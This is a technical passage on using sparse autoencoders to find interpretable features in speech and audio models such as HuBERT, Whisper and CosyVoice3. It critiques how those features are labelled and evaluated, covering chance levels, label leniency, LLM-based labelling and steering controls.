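Instead of using the units or guessing at directions, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder to find directions. A common version, which Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, works as follows:

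1. Record a layer's activations $x$ on many inputs.
2. Compute a longer list of feature activations $z$, and set all but the $k$ largest to zero.
3. Multiply each remaining feature activation by that feature's own direction, and add the results to get a reconstruction $\hat x$.
4. Adjust the weights to make $\hat x$ closer to $x$.

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$$

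Other versions add a penalty of $\lambda\sum_j |z_j|$ to the loss instead of fixing the number of active features, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Some features may never become active, so Du and colleagues also train inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones leave out.

For the four units above, an autoencoder could learn six features, one for each pair of units, and reconstruct any of the six sounds with a single active feature. But three pairs of sounds give an activation of 1 on every unit: laughter and a slammed door, /s/ and singing, and /n/ and barking. Each pair explains these activations perfectly with two features, so the training loss can't determine which explanation is right.

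The training also uses no attribute labels, so researchers have to label the features afterwards. They use the same kinds of score that they use for units, and errors in those scores carry over to the labels. Du and colleagues, for example, look for emotion features in a model that generates speech as a series of tokens, each a short piece of sound. They count a feature as active in a sentence if it is active on any token, then compare emotional sentences with neutral ones that have the same text and voice. This matching removes many other differences, but not differences in recording length. A feature active on a random 1 per cent of tokens would count as active in 63 per cent of sentences with 100 tokens and 73 per cent of those with 130. If sad speech is slower, and so takes more tokens, such a feature could look like a sadness feature.

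Features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (*AudioSAE*, 2026) trained autoencoders on every encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. Each autoencoder turned 768 activations into 6,144 features, about 50 of which were active per frame. They describe more than half of the features as consistent between two training runs, meaning that a feature from one run was active on largely the same frames as some feature from the other. In HuBERT, the share was 70 per cent in the tenth layer, 51 per cent in the twelfth and 7 per cent in the first.

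### Phone accuracy when any feature may be right

Aparin and colleagues labelled a feature with a phone if that phone made up more than half of the frames on which the feature was active. They counted a test frame as correct if at least one active feature had the right label. Accuracy for the last layers was 0.92 in Whisper and 0.89 in HuBERT.

The rule is lenient because it does not penalize wrong labels. If the active features are labelled /s/, /z/, /t/ and /aa/, the frame counts as correct for any of those four phones. If each of four active features had the right label on half of the frames, independently of the others, at least one would be right on 94 per cent of frames, but nobody could tell from the features alone which label was correct.

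Even random labels can do well under this rule. With 40 equally common phones:

| Labelled features active on a frame | Frames correct with random labels |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 50 | 72% |

Aparin and colleagues report no chance level. A permutation test could estimate one by shuffling the phone labels among the features. Shuffling the frame labels before labelling the features would set the chance level too low, because almost no feature would then have one phone on more than half of its frames. A stricter test would allow only one guess per frame, such as the label of the most active labelled feature.

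They also tested whether they could remove one vowel without affecting the others, using recordings of five people saying letters of the alphabet. They ranked features by how well each distinguished the letter "A", removed them in that order, and retrained a classifier after each removal. Removing 1,152 features, about 19 per cent of the total, made "A" almost completely unrecognisable. The other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27 per cent of the features were gone, which suggests that the features separate the vowels to some extent.

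The figure of 1,152 depends heavily on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, removing 160 to 400 features from HuBERT's last layer was enough. Aparin and colleagues prefer the classifier without the penalty because it can use any information that remains, but they acknowledge that it was unstable because there were more features than training recordings. Neither number measures how many features HuBERT itself uses for "A", since the later classifier is a separate model.

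### Audio features are harder to label

Some studies use language models to label features automatically. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) labeled features this way in CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech system that contains a language model. They used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to write a label for each feature from its five strongest activations, and then to rate how well the label matched other examples, some from the same feature and some from different ones.

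The AUROC is the probability that a real example gets a higher rating than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the layer studied most closely, the AUROC was 0.921 for features active mainly on text, 0.653 for those active mainly on speech, and 0.558 for those active on both.

The gap doesn't necessarily mean that audio features are less interpretable. For text, Gemini received the exact token that activated the feature, but for speech it received a one-second clip, which contains about 12 phones at TIMIT's typical phone length. A feature that responds only to /s/ is hard to identify from such clips, and many clips from other features will also contain an /s/. Gemini may also be worse at describing sounds. In the *AudioSAE* experiments, an automatic captioning system described a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces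 via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also warns that audio models can't yet describe features as reliably as language models can for text.

Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that the scores could also be too high, because the same model wrote and checked the labels and might repeat its own mistakes. All the real examples came from each feature's 20 strongest activations, so the test doesn't show whether the label fits weaker ones.

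Changing the features provides separate evidence. When Koriagin and colleagues strongly increased one "laughter" feature, a separate program's estimate of the probability of laughter rose from 0.015 to 0.791. Changing a "speaker gender" feature in one direction raised the estimated probability of a male voice from 0.629 to 0.944, and changing it in the other direction lowered the probability to 0.063. Both features clearly affect the speech, but the "speaker gender" feature could still be a pitch feature if the gender classifier relies on pitch.

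Such experiments also need a control for the autoencoder, because its reconstruction differs from the original activations. Aparin and colleagues altered 100 features, which reduced the average share of non-speech clips that Whisper treated as speech from 0.37 to 0.11. But on one of the three collections of clips, replacing Whisper's activations with their reconstructions was enough to lower the share from 0.51 to 0.36.

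### Units and learned features in the same speech model

Aparin and colleagues make a small comparison between HuBERT's original coordinates and the learned features. One or two of the best features were enough to distinguish a vowel from the others, as were one or two of the best coordinates. With the penalised classifier, erasing a vowel took fewer features than coordinates, even though there are eight times as many features. The features may therefore concentrate the information about a vowel somewhat more than the coordinates do, without making it any easier to find.

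A sparse autoencoder can also lose information about an attribute. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, studied networks that compress audio into codes. They trained classifiers to distinguish American from British accents, using either the original representation or the autoencoder's features. When the number of active features was 5 per cent of the size of the original representation, the classifiers' F1 scores fell by 3 to 23 points. The loss mostly disappeared at 25 per cent or more. Some of the largest losses were in EnCodec, whose representation has 128 numbers, so the 5 per cent setting allowed only seven active features.

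Neither study compares learned features with the units that are most likely to be interpretable. The HuBERT comparison uses the 768 outputs of a whole block, which have no activation function of their own, instead of the 3,072 first-layer feed-forward units that Lin and colleagues recorded in MelHuBERT. A fairer test would be to train an autoencoder on the activations of those 3,072 units, then score the units, the learned features and a random rotation of the units on the same new recordings. Switching off equally large sets of units and features would also show which the network depends on more, if researchers subtracted any damage caused by the autoencoder's reconstruction alone.
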